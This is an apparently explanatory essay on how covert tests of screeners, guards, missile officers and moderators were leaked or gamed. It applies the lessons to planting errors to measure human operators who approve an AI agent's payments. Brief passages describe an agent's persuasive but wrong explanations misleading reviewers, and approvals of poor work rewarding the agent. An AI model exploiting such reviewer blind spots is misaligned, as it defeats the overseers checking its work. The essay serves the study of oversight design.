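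In February 2004, screeners at the airport in Jackson, Mississippi, learned what the testers looked like, what weapons they carried and where the weapons were hidden. According to a TSA spokesman cited in *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (AviationPros, 2007), some Jackson screeners had seen the same testers while on temporary duty at two nearby airports and told their colleagues when they returned. The TSA responded by spacing out its tests of neighbouring airports.

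The inspector general couldn't establish for certain where the information had come from, but found that it had reached people at all levels of the TSA's staff at the airport, according to the Picayune Item's *Report says Jackson TSA employees cheated on inspections* (2007). The allegations became public because current and former employees spoke to a local newspaper. The DHS Office of Inspector General examined Jackson and five other airports, and cautioned in *TSA's Management of Aviation Security Activities at Jackson-Evers International* (2008) that it was not suggesting such problems were common across the TSA.

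### The email of April 2006

The inspector general's own tests leaked too. His office had reached Jacksonville, Florida, the third of 14 airports in a series of tests, when a TSA communications unit sent 388 staff around the country an email with the subject line "Notice of Possible Security Test". The unit wrote that the testers changed the dates on boarding passes, and described a white woman whose identity card had a picture of an Asian woman.

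A senior TSA official recalled the message about covert testing after 14 minutes, but the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) found that at least 187 people had already read it. Four of the recipients worked at airports that the inspector general had not yet tested. He had 11 airports left and could have changed his testers or methods, but nobody at the TSA told him about the message.

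The TSA denied any intention to cheat. Its head, Kip Hawley, told a congressional committee in November 2007 that the email was a mistake and said, "There's been no tip off, no cheating" (Government Executive, *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing*). He said the sender was worried that terrorists might be posing as transport officials (AviationPros, *TSA*, 2007). In 2009, the agency added that airport police had spread the warning first, and that the tests concerned airports, not the TSA's own operations. A spokesman told Nextgov there was no evidence that the message had compromised the tests (*Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test*).

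The inspector general answered that the tests included TSA screening and that the email named government agencies as the testers. He argued that if the TSA had feared an attack, it would have alerted the FBI, the air marshals or its own intelligence staff, but it contacted none of them.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the TSA saw a terrorist threat, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to raise the screeners' scores. The agency might also have kept quiet about an embarrassing mistake. The inspector general doesn't show that any screener passed a test because of the email, either. But whatever the sender intended, a screener who has read a description of the tester can pass without being more alert than usual.

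### Guards at a nuclear site

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores and processes uranium for nuclear weapons. Its guards train against mock attackers, using laser weapons and sensors that record hits. In a June 2003 exercise, they faced four attacks. Computer simulations had predicted they would lose at least two, but they won all four. The site's manager, a government official, found this suspicious and asked questions.

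The Energy Department's inspector general reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two of the guards being tested had seen computer simulations of all four attacks shortly before the exercise. The inspector general judged the results tainted and unreliable. This was a problem because the department wanted realistic data for planning the site's defences.

Guards also described cheating in the Oak Ridge complex that went back to the 1980s. They said they had learned in advance which building and even which wall the attackers would choose, and had parked trucks as obstacles. They also said that managers had replaced weaker guards with better-prepared ones for the exercise, and that some guards had disabled their sensors by removing the batteries or covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline. These accounts rest partly on old memories, so they are weaker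 evidence than the 2003 leak. If they are accurate, the cheating saved the guards from defeat and their employer, a contractor, from a poor rating.

The simulation exposed the leak because it gave the manager an independent estimate of how well the guards should do. A company could get a similar estimate by showing its planted invoices to reviewers who have never seen one. If those reviewers catch 60 per cent and the regular operators catch 95 per cent, the company should check whether the operators have learned to recognise planted invoices, though they may just be more skilled.

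### Missile officers who wanted full marks

In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency test. The officers control nuclear missiles from underground launch centres, and the test covers subjects such as safety rules and launch procedures. Some had texted the answers to others, and some knew about the cheating but didn't report it. Investigators found the messages by accident during an inquiry into illegal drugs. The Air Force first implicated 34 officers, but within weeks the number rose to 92, about half of the launch officers at the base.

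The Air Force missile launch officers who cheated on their tests needed 90 per cent to pass, and most could probably have reached it honestly. When the Air Force retested launch officers at all its missile bases, about 95 per cent passed. Deborah Lee James, the civilian head of the Air Force, concluded that the officers had cheated because they felt they needed 100 per cent. Commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so an honest 93 could damage a career. The cheating also let commanders report crews with nearly perfect marks.

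The retest suggests that the cheating hid less incompetence than one might fear. But it was another test of the same kind, so it can't show how well the officers would perform in a launch centre. Commanders could also no longer use perfect scores to tell which officers knew the material best. Strathern made a similar point about the upper-second-class degree.

Nine commanders lost their posts, although the Air Force didn't accuse them of taking part in the cheating, and the head of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force also changed the tests to pass or fail, so that nobody could gain from a perfect mark. This was an advantage because people had cheated to score above the standard.

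### Moderators who have to agree with an auditor

In 2019, the journalist Casey Newton reported for *The Verge* on content moderators at Cognizant, a Facebook contractor, who decided whether posts broke Facebook's rules. Every week, auditors at the company rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and the share they agreed with became the moderator's accuracy score. The target at Cognizant's office in Phoenix, Arizona, was 95 per cent.

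The score measured whether moderators agreed with auditors, even when both were wrong. One worker pointed out that if a moderator and an auditor both allowed an obvious offer of heroin, the system counted the decision as correct. Suppose moderators can only keep or remove a post, and the auditor gets ten posts in every hundred wrong. A moderator who makes no mistakes will score 90, which is below the target. Someone who has learned to predict the auditor's decisions, including the mistakes, will score 100 while getting ten posts wrong.

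Moderators could lose their jobs over low scores, so they had a strong reason to argue about individual decisions. One former auditor told Newton that moderators had threatened him so often over his marks that he began bringing a gun to work. Facebook checked some of the auditors' decisions, but its staff could be wrong too. A high score benefited both the moderator and Cognizant, which had a target to meet for its client. Moderators dealt with the auditors in person, so they could learn how the auditors judged difficult posts without needing leaked information.

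The weakness became public because employees talked to a reporter. Their interviews are good evidence of how the scoring worked and what it felt like, but they don't show how often moderators and auditors made the same error, which nobody measured.

The same problem could affect audits of AI oversight. Suppose an auditor rechecks the finance operator's approvals and sees the agent's explanation of each payment. If an explanation is persuasive but wrong, the operator and the auditor may both accept it, and the audit will score the mistaken approval as correct. The auditor would be less likely to repeat the operator's mistake if they judged the invoice before seeing the agent's explanation or the operator's decision.

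### Managers and the rule about the gap

Managers can change the results of a whole team, while an operator who cheats alone can usually change only one person's, and managers often have more to gain. They may know when a test is coming, and they choose who works that day and decide what happens to an employee who objects. Managers at San Francisco arranged the warnings themselves. Commanders at Malmstrom made a perfect score so valuable that their officers arranged the cheating. A company that investigates only its operators could miss both kinds of involvement.

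Since fiscal year 2018, the TSA has tried to encourage honest testing by including the gap between local and headquarters detection rates in the annual evaluations of airport security directors and their regional superiors. The gap must stay within the agency's limit, so a director who lets the local tests leak risks a worse evaluation. The gap generally narrowed between the second half of fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018, although at the checkpoint it still exceeded the limit. The narrowing coincided with the new rule, but GAO doesn't show that the rule caused it.

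The gap between local and headquarters test results is also a metric, and a manager can game it. Suppose an airport's screeners detect 80 per cent of threats in local tests and 60 per cent in headquarters tests, and the gap may not exceed five percentage points. The director could stop leaks about the local tests, which might lower the local rate to 62, or warn screeners when the headquarters team arrives, which might raise the headquarters rate to 78. Either way the gap is two points, but in the second case both rates are too high. Directors would be able to give such a warning because headquarters notifies the airport's director before its tests begin. GAO reports no instance of a director doing so, though San Francisco's managers had used the same kind of advance notice to warn their checkpoints.

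The gap can also be small when screeners are doing badly. An airport that detected 30 per cent of threats in both kinds of test would have no gap, so it would meet the requirement. Improving the screening might not affect the director's evaluation, because the gap would stay the same if both rates rose by 20 points.

Chance alone can also produce a gap between the two teams' results. If each team ran 20 tests at an airport where screeners always had a 70 per cent chance of finding the item, the two detection rates would still differ by ten points or more about three times in five. A director could fail the requirement through bad luck, and would then have a reason to interfere with tests that had been honest. GAO's comparison avoided most of this problem by pooling thousands of tests from across the country, so the gap is a useful warning about the testing programme as a whole but a much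 less reliable basis for judging one manager.

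## Hidden tests and planted errors

The screeners at San Francisco and Jackson could beat covert tests because someone had told them which passenger to look for. Knowing only that the TSA sometimes sent testers would have helped them much less. A company that plants errors can likewise tell its operators about the programme, as long as they can't identify which items are tests.

Suppose an operator knows that some of the week's 600 payments are false ones planted as tests, but doesn't know which. She can't save her attention for the tests, so if the programme makes her more careful, she will be more careful with real payments too. Hospital staff who cleaned their hands in front of an auditor could see when the auditor left, so they had no such reason to keep it up. Hiding the whole programme would also be difficult, because the secret would last only until an operator caught a planted invoice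 and asked the supplier about it.

### How threat image projection works

Airports have used hidden tests of this kind for at least two decades. Threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags while screeners work. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked at the cabin baggage checkpoints of a European airport between 2015 and 2019.

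A screener who took over an X-ray machine, usually for about 20 minutes, logged in with a personal ID so that the system could record her answers under her name. In 2.9 per cent of the images of passengers' bags, the software inserted a picture of a threat from a library of about 1,000, at a random position in the bag. Most of the pictures showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. When a screener suspected something, she pressed a button, and the software immediately showed her whether it had inserted a threat.

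If the item a screener flagged had been projected, she examined the image again without it, since the bag might also contain a real threat. If the item hadn't been projected, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that tells screeners they have missed a projected threat if they don't respond within a set time.

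The screeners knew the system monitored them. Their score was their hit rate on the projected threats. EU rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold.

A company could do much the same with payments. The software would change the account number on a real invoice, show the altered invoice to the operator and record the answer. It would then reveal the test and present the original invoice for review. Without this second review, a real error in the same invoice could go through unexamined.

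Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who only ever encounter projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected nothing. An operator who rejects a payment and reads "this was not a test" might similarly conclude that the payment is fine. Airports guard against this mistake by searching the bag manually. A company would need someone to investigate the rejected payment before anyone could approve it.

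### Whether the scores predict real detection

A good score might mean only that a screener is good at finding pictures of prohibited items, rather than the items themselves. To check, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of covert tests, which used real prohibited items hidden in baggage. The full data set contained 1,199,838 projected threats and 728 screeners, but the comparison used only the 474 screeners who had also faced covert tests.

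Each increase of one standard deviation in a screener's projected-threat score was associated with nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. The odds ratio is 1.481 in the text of the results and 1.463 in the table of coefficients. Screeners passed 79 per cent of the covert tests on average, and for a screener with that chance of passing, either ratio implies a rise to about 85 per cent.

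The paper also gives two figures for the number of covert tests, 1,184 and 1,194, and two for the number of screeners who took them, 474 and 468. These differences are too small to matter, but its separate counts for guns, bombs, knives and other items add up to 1,483, which is harder to explain.

Part of each projected-threat score also came after the covert test it was supposed to predict, because the researchers averaged each screener's results from the six months before and after the test. Staff discussed each covert test with the screeners involved, and some may have improved as a result. The airport ran its own covert tests, and that arrangement produced suspiciously good results in the United States. But a leak that helped everyone pass would probably have hidden the relation between the two sets of results rather than created it.

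Even if the relation is sound, the two scores aren't interchangeable. Screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so a screener with a score of 90 per cent will probably find fewer than 90 per cent of real threats. Test difficulty also mattered more than the screener's skill. In the hardest covert tests, the odds of success were 12 per cent of those in the easiest. A screener with a 90 per cent chance of passing an easy test would have about an even chance of passing a hard one. A company that plants only easy errors could therefore learn who its better operators are and still badly overestimate how many errors they catch.

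Earlier evidence was mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) mainly studied whether a short tablet test could predict TSA officers' performance at the checkpoint. According to Buser and colleagues, they also compared projected-threat scores with covert-test results, and found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in the other. A correlation of 0.31 means that one score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

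The covert tests may partly explain weak results like these. Screeners in the European study took only about 2.5 covert tests each, so their results depended heavily on luck, and no other score could match them closely, however well it measured skill. The newer study is better evidence because it pooled more than a thousand covert tests, but it comes from a single airport.

### How many tests a fair score takes

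A screener's score on projected threats also depends on luck, because some screeners happen to get easier images. Psychologists measure how much luck affects scores with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has a reliability of 0.7, 70 per cent of the variation comes from real differences and 30 per cent from luck.

More tests give luck more chance to even out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability r₂ of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

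r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

Buser and colleagues found that the formula described their data well. At their airport, about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. For a reliability of 0.8, the formula gives k = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.71, so a screener would need about 171 tests. For 0.9, k is about 3.86, which means about 386 tests.

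The table shows how long this would take an operator who reviews 50 AI actions a day, if 2.9 per cent of them are planted errors.

| Reliability | Planted errors needed | Items reviewed | Working days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | about 3,450 | 69 |
| 0.8 | 171 | about 5,900 | 118 |
| 0.9 | 386 | about 13,300 | 266 |

A reliability of 0.7 is generally enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. At 50 actions a day, the operator would have to work for more than a year to produce a score that reliable. By then, the company will probably have updated the AI agent, and the operator may have become better or worse at the job.

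These figures may be too optimistic. Over the whole four years, screeners needed to see an average of 125, 214 and 481 projected threats for their scores to reach the three levels of reliability. In the last six months they needed 189, 324 and 728, and none saw as many as 728. Scores had risen over the years, which made the screeners harder to tell apart. When almost all screeners catch almost every threat, a few lucky or unlucky images can change the ranking.

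The number of tests needed also depends on how much the operators differ. If screeners catch about 80 per cent of projected threats, a reliability of 0.7 after 100 tests implies that their true catch rates have a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Operators who approve an AI agent's actions may differ more, since few have been selected and trained the way airport screeners are. If their true catch rates had twice that standard deviation, about 25 tests would give the same reliability.

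High reliability only means that a company can tell its operators apart. To judge how good one operator is, it should look at the uncertainty in that person's catch rate. Someone who catches 80 of 100 planted errors has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 71 to 87 per cent, regardless of how colleagues score. That is precise enough to reveal an operator who approves almost everything, but not to justify paying one operator more than another for scoring 82 instead of 78.

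A company can get a useful answer much faster by measuring the team rather than each operator. Twenty operators who each review 50 actions a day would together face 100 planted errors in less than four days. Their combined catch rate could show whether a new version of the software makes errors easier to spot, or whether the whole team does worse on Friday afternoons. Planting errors in a tenth of all actions would give each operator 100 tests in 20 working days, but errors that frequent would change how people search.

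### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, people missed 30 per cent of targets, up from 7 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience doesn't remove the effect, which earlier research cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found in trained radiologists and TSA officers, and in drivers watching for road hazards.

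People miss rare targets partly because they become less willing to say they have seen something. As *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains, both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate fall when targets are rare. People decide sooner that nothing is there, and they look at fewer objects in each image. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) offers a different account, in which people's minds wander more often when targets are rare and they miss the ones that appear in the meantime.

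Threat image projection gives screeners more threats to find, partly to counter the prevalence effect. The laboratory evidence for this is not very encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. These bursts also increased false alarms, so people may have become more willing to flag things without getting better at telling targets from harmless objects. A company that plants errors should therefore also expect more sound payments to be rejected.

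Making people respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets, which is another reason to doubt a one-minute minimum for reviews. Having two people search together did not help either. Adding frequent targets of another kind did not make people better at finding the rare ones, so an operator who often sees planted wrong amounts may be no better at spotting a rare false account number.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, the medical counterpart of planted errors, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted errors may still be useful for measuring operators, but the finding suggests that a company should compare them with a second reviewer before paying for them as a way to improve detection.

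The prevalence effect also complicates the measurement, because planted errors can alter the vigilance they are supposed to measure. If the AI agent gets one payment in 500 wrong, an operator who is never tested will go days without seeing an error. With planted errors in 2.9 per cent of payments, about one payment in 32 will contain an error, planted or real. The company therefore records the catch rate of an operator who sees errors about 15 times as often as the agent alone would produce them.

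This needn't be misleading if the company plants errors at the same rate all year, because the test conditions are then the normal working conditions, but it is misleading if the company plants them for a month, records the catch rate and stops. A similar problem arises if planted errors make up a tenth of all payments so that the company can get a score quickly, because that score may overstate the catch rate once the company plants fewer. Planting errors at a low, steady rate takes longer to produce a score, but the score is more useful.

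### When operators can tell what is a test

An operator who can recognise planted errors can catch them without checking the work. Software that creates these errors may leave traces, such as an invoice number out of sequence or a supplier with no earlier payments. Similarly, in threat image projection, a knife may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun may lie at an odd angle in a neatly packed suitcase.

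Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected-threat images for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). The screeners saw a visible flaw in how the software had placed the item in 24 per cent of the images. They considered 26 per cent unrealistic as scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. Overall, 34 per cent of the images had at least one of these problems.

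Most of the problems came from trays of loose belongings. When the software projected a threat onto loose items, 65 per cent of the images had a flaw or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8 per cent when it used a bag. This suggests that planted invoices should be detailed and appear to come from a regular supplier, because a false account number is much easier to hide there than in a one-line request from a stranger.

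The same researchers then measured how much the flaws helped screeners. In *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025), security officers searched images from an international airport in a simulated task. They detected threats more often when these aligned poorly with the rest of the bag, but the effect was small compared with other influences. Flaws appeared in about one image in six. That figure is better compared with the earlier study's 24 per cent than with its 34 per cent, which also includes unrealistic scenarios, so the two studies don't show that the problem halved.

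A company can estimate how much recognition could inflate a score. If operators recognise a share q of the planted errors and always flag those, but catch only a share h of the rest, the recorded catch rate is

q + (1 − q)h

An operator who catches 60 per cent of realistic errors would score 67 per cent if one in six planted errors were recognisable as planted, and 73 per cent if one in three were. The small effect in the 2025 study suggests that screeners are far from recognising every flawed image. But an operator with a good reason to raise the score might learn to look for the flaws. The researchers warned in 2022 that screeners might search for signs of projection instead of threats.

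Instant feedback makes it easier to learn those signs. Each message that reveals a test gives the operator another example of what tests look like, so after 100 planted errors an attentive operator has many to learn from. A company could delay the feedback until the end of the week, but it would then be less useful as training. Until then, an operator who had rejected a planted payment might also waste time trying to contact a supplier about a fake invoice.

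A test can also become familiar through repetition. The European airport used two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, and each weapon appeared in four pictures taken from different angles. At the average rate of 345 projected threats every six months, a screener would have seen the same weapon about once every nine months, if the libraries had no weapons in common. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures every year. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether scores rose because screeners got better at finding threats or because they learned the pictures.

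The problem would be worse with a small collection. An operator who reviews 50 actions a day at the same rate of testing would get through 40 planted invoices in under six weeks, and then the company would have to reuse them. To check whether familiarity is inflating the scores, the company could compare catch rates for new and old planted errors. If operators catch 95 per cent of the old ones and 70 per cent of the new ones, 70 per cent is the better guide to how often they would catch a real error.

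Operators can also pass on what they have learned, as the screeners in Jackson did. If the software selects at random and separately for each operator, nobody can warn a colleague that the next invoice is false. But one operator can still tell another that the planted invoices all come from suppliers added that week. A company therefore has to vary how it makes the errors as well as when it plants them.

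### Errors nobody thought to plant

Planted errors test operators only on the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If the company plants only wrong amounts and false account numbers, the catch rate doesn't measure how operators handle a genuine invoice for goods that never arrived. Threat image projection similarly tests only how well screeners read X-ray images, while covert tests can also measure how well they search a bag by hand or pat down a passenger. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend that airports keep their covert tests.

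Omissions are also hard to notice because there is nothing to see. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI models and two commercial AI review tools on ten psychology papers containing a total of 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, information that Litvak had deleted from a paper. The result may not apply to human reviewers, but it suggests that a company should include omissions among its planted errors, for instance by removing the agent's note that a supplier changed its bank details the day before.

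The choice of planted errors can greatly change a catch rate. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden defect in 75 per cent of attempts at one task and in 8 per cent at another. A company would judge the same operators quite good or almost useless, depending on whether it planted errors like those in the easier or the harder task.

Operators may also learn to favour the kinds of error that the company plants most. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people prioritised targets that appeared often and targets that earned a higher reward. When the two conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect, although unequal rewards helped people detect the rare targets quickly and accurately. If three-quarters of the planted errors are wrong amounts, a larger bonus for catching false account numbers may only partly correct operators' bias towards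 looking for wrong amounts.

A company can reduce the problem by basing its planted errors on mistakes that auditors, suppliers or banks have found in past payments, but this leaves out mistakes that nobody has found. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors in the psychology papers compare with the errors in real papers, and a company that plants false invoices will rarely know how those compare with its real errors. The catch rate is therefore an estimate only for the kinds of error the company planted, and applying it to other kinds is a guess.

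### When a planted error gets through

Threat image projection is safe because there is no real gun in the bag, so missing the picture can't hurt anyone. But approving an AI agent's action normally makes it happen. If an operator approves a planted payment with a false account number, the software has to stop it before any money leaves the bank.

An operator who reviews 50 actions a day and catches 60 per cent of the planted errors will approve about 145 of them in a working year of 250 days. A company with 50 such operators would have to stop more than 7,000 false payments a year. If its safeguard failed once in a thousand times, about seven of them would go through, and the tests would cause the kind of loss that the operators are there to prevent.

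The safest design shows the planted error only on the operator's screen. The software displays a false account number but never writes it to the payment system, so nobody has to stop a bad payment later. This works for a payment, where the operator makes one decision about one document. It is harder when the operator can open the real files to check the agent's work, because a careful operator would notice that the file doesn't match the screen. The company would have to change the file too, or at least a copy of it, which creates more ways for the error to get into real systems.

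People can also spread a planted error even when the software works correctly. An operator who approves a false account number might copy it into an email to a colleague. Telling the operator about the missed test immediately, rather than at the end of the week, would help prevent this.

Approving an error can also corrupt the developer's data. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which developers treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent performed well and use them to train or evaluate it. A tired operator who approves poor work then rewards the agent for it. Approvals of planted errors could have the same effect unless the company first removes them from the data.

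### Planted errors in the oversight of AI

There is no known trial from 2025 or 2026 in which an organisation planted errors in the everyday work of people who oversee AI and tracked their scores over time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that research on what overseers do in real settings is only beginning.

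The closest evidence comes from experiments with recruited participants. Anthropic's testers each faced only one dangerous command, which is far too few to score anyone. The coding experiment suggests that planted errors can detect differences in skill, since beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but it included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often participants used AI agents made no measurable difference.

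In the coding experiment, participants did better in the second half of the session, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them the results of their first three tasks. The feedback may have made them check more carefully, which is the effect airports hope feedback has on screeners. But every participant got feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. Participants remained about as confident in their wrong solutions as before.

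Even the second-half results may overstate how well people catch errors when they oversee AI agents every day. Most of the tasks contained faulty code, whereas a good agent might make a mistake only once in several hundred actions. If the prevalence effect applies to reading code and invoices as it does to searching images, the same people would miss a larger share of defects at work than they did in the laboratory.

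AI oversight most lacks a counterpart to the comparison of projected threats with covert tests. A company with a planted-error programme could make a similar comparison by having auditors recheck a random sample of each operator's approvals without seeing the operator's score. If operators who catch more planted errors also let fewer real ones through, the company would have a reason to trust the score. The audit would need to be large, because with one real error in 500 payments, auditors who rechecked 5,000 approvals would find at most about ten errors.

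## How much operators should know about the scoring rule

A company that hides its planted errors among ordinary work can either tell operators what it scores or keep the scoring rule secret, so that they don't know which indicators count, how much weight each one has or which kinds of error the tests cover. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of secrecy to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the exam would cover. In 2004, after health service organisations in England had gamed a published list of indicators, Bevan and Hood argued similarly in the *British Medical Journal* for more randomness in how the government assessed them.

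The argument for keeping the scoring rule secret has four premises. Operators move their effort towards whatever they know the company scores. They can't work out a hidden rule from the feedback they get. When they are unsure what counts, they spread their effort over everything that might. Finally, the improvement in checking is worth more than the trust the company loses through secrecy.

### When people know the timetable

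There is good field evidence that people adjust to checks they can predict. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitoring stations sample the air only once every six days. *Unwatched Pollution*, an early draft by Zou (2017), describes this schedule as announced. In the published version, Zou used satellite data to compare the days and found that the air was significantly worse on the five unmonitored ones. Polluters cut their emissions briefly around the monitored days, especially in periods of high pollution, when a city was more likely to break the legal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which Zou takes as a sign that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

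A six-day cycle falls on a different weekday each time, so the weekly rhythm of factories and traffic can't easily explain the gap. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have high levels of airborne particles, and wood product manufacturing and mining were common there. Like the score for an audited week, the readings were accurate for the monitored days but a poor guide to the others.

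People can also avoid a check by controlling what gets measured, even if they don't know the timetable. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States for signs that local authorities had shut them down strategically, and found clusters with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. An operator who can choose when to log in to the scored queue, or which payments to pass to a colleague, has similar control.

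An experiment in Chile comes closer to testing secrecy itself. Chile bans the sale of hake every September, while the fish reproduce. The economists Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak randomly varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited vendors who sold it illegally, then sent mystery shoppers to find out who was still selling it. Predictable inspections worked less well than unpredictable ones. Frequent inspections also worked less well than infrequent ones, because vendors learned to exploit loopholes, such as by claiming their fish was frozen stock from before the ban.

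Because vendors were randomly assigned to patterns, this is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of monitored and unmonitored days. It also suggests that a company could weaken its own programme by testing more often, if operators learn something from each test about the next. Neither study involved people who check machines, and both concerned when inspectors would come more than what they would look for. But operators could probably exploit a pattern more easily, because they would only have to choose which part of an invoice to read, while fish vendors and factories had to change their business.

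### How long a rule stays secret

A rule that stays the same is hard to keep secret from people who receive scores. Suppose the company reports a composite score each month but not the weights. An operator with 40 points for review time, 40 for overrides and 60 for planted errors caught gets a composite score of 48. The next month she leaves prompts open longer, which raises her review-time points to 90 and her composite score to 63. If nothing else has changed, a gain of 15 from an increase of 50 means review time has a weight of 0.3. She can repeat the experiment with overrides, then work out the third weight because the weights add up to 1.

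She doesn't need the company's records for this, since she can time her own reviews and count her own rejections. Luck in her catch rate would add noise to the results, but several operators could average it out by comparing scores.

An operator can also work out which kinds of error the company plants. Suppose the AI agent might make ten kinds of error, and the company plants two of them in equal numbers and reveals each test as soon as the operator has answered. After five tests, there is a 94 per cent chance that she has seen both kinds. If she reviews 50 actions a day and 2.9 per cent of them contain planted errors, five tests take less than four days. She will need a little longer to be confident that the tests never include the other eight kinds.

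No known experiment has tested whether overseers of AI infer hidden rules in this way, and some may never try. A company that wants to prevent it can stop reporting scores and test results, but then operators learn nothing from their mistakes. Or it can change the rule regularly, for example by drawing two new kinds of error at random every month, so that what operators learn one month is of little help the next.

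### Spreading effort or giving up

Hiding the rule doesn't always make people more thorough. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares announcing what a test covers to telling drivers where police are watching for speeding. Drivers slow down on the few miles that the police say they are watching. If the police don't say, drivers may slow down everywhere or decide that the risk on any one mile is too small to worry about.

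Suppose an AI agent can make ten kinds of error and the company's tests cover two of them. Checking for each kind takes the operator one unit of effort, and missing a tested kind brings a penalty equivalent to four units. If she knows which two kinds the tests cover, she checks for both and ignores the other eight. If she doesn't know, each kind has a two in ten chance of being tested, so the average penalty for not checking for it is 0.8 units. That is less than the effort of checking, so she checks for nothing.

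If the penalty for missing a tested kind is instead 6, neglecting any one kind carries an average penalty of 1.2, so she checks for all ten. After an announcement, she would still check for only two. With these numbers, secrecy is better if the penalty for a miss is above 5, and an announcement is better if it is between 1 and 5. Below 1, she won't check for anything either way.

The same reasoning applies to differences between operators. Lazear finds that incentives need to be concentrated on fewer things for people who find the work hard. In a school, this means telling pupils who struggle to learn exactly what the test will require. Suppose again that the penalty for a miss is 4. In the morning, when the effort of each check is equivalent to a penalty of 0.5, an operator will check for all ten kinds under a secret rule. By late afternoon, when she is tired and that effort is equivalent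 to a penalty of 1, she will check for none. Secrecy would therefore fail in the situation that Mitchell and colleagues worry about most, when operators are too tired to read what they approve.

A company could make secrecy work by increasing the penalty, but that would also give operators more reason to find out the secret. Another way is to test more kinds of error. If the tests covered three kinds instead of two, an operator who neglected any one kind would lose 1.2 on average, even with a penalty of 4, and so would check for all ten.

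If the company can't afford more tests, it can concentrate them in certain weeks. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that short periods of intense surveillance at random times can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime. In the example, the company could test three kinds of error in two weeks out of three and none in the other, and announce which weeks have tests but not which kinds of error they cover. The operator would check for all ten kinds in the test weeks, an average of 6.7 kinds a week overall, although the company would plant no more errors than before.

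For oversight, though, the weeks without tests are a serious drawback. A driver who speeds on an unwatched day usually does no harm, but the AI agent makes as many mistakes in the third week as in the other two, and nobody is looking for them. The police can accept unwatched days if crackdowns minimise the total number of crimes, but a company that has to stop one catastrophic payment may prefer less thorough checking that never lapses.

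### A coin toss between two rewards

In Lazear's example, the operator either checks for a kind of error or doesn't. In Ederer and colleagues' model, workers divide their effort between two tasks, and they know which task is easier for them but their employer doesn't. One operator may find it easier to check amounts and another to check account numbers, and the manager can't tell which operator is which. The company wants both operators to do both checks.

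If a company publishes a fixed bonus for each check, operators put all their effort into whichever check pays them more for that effort. Offering a choice of such bonus plans, in the hope that each operator picks the one that suits the company, doesn't solve the problem. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published plans of this kind will get both types of operator to work on both checks.

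Suppose that the company instead tosses a coin, after the work is done, to decide which of the two checks will count. An operator who dislikes risk can protect herself by doing some of each. In the simplest version of the model, where the other check earns nothing, the gap between her effort on the easier check, e₁, and on the harder one, e₂, is

e₁ − e₂ = ln λ / (rβ)

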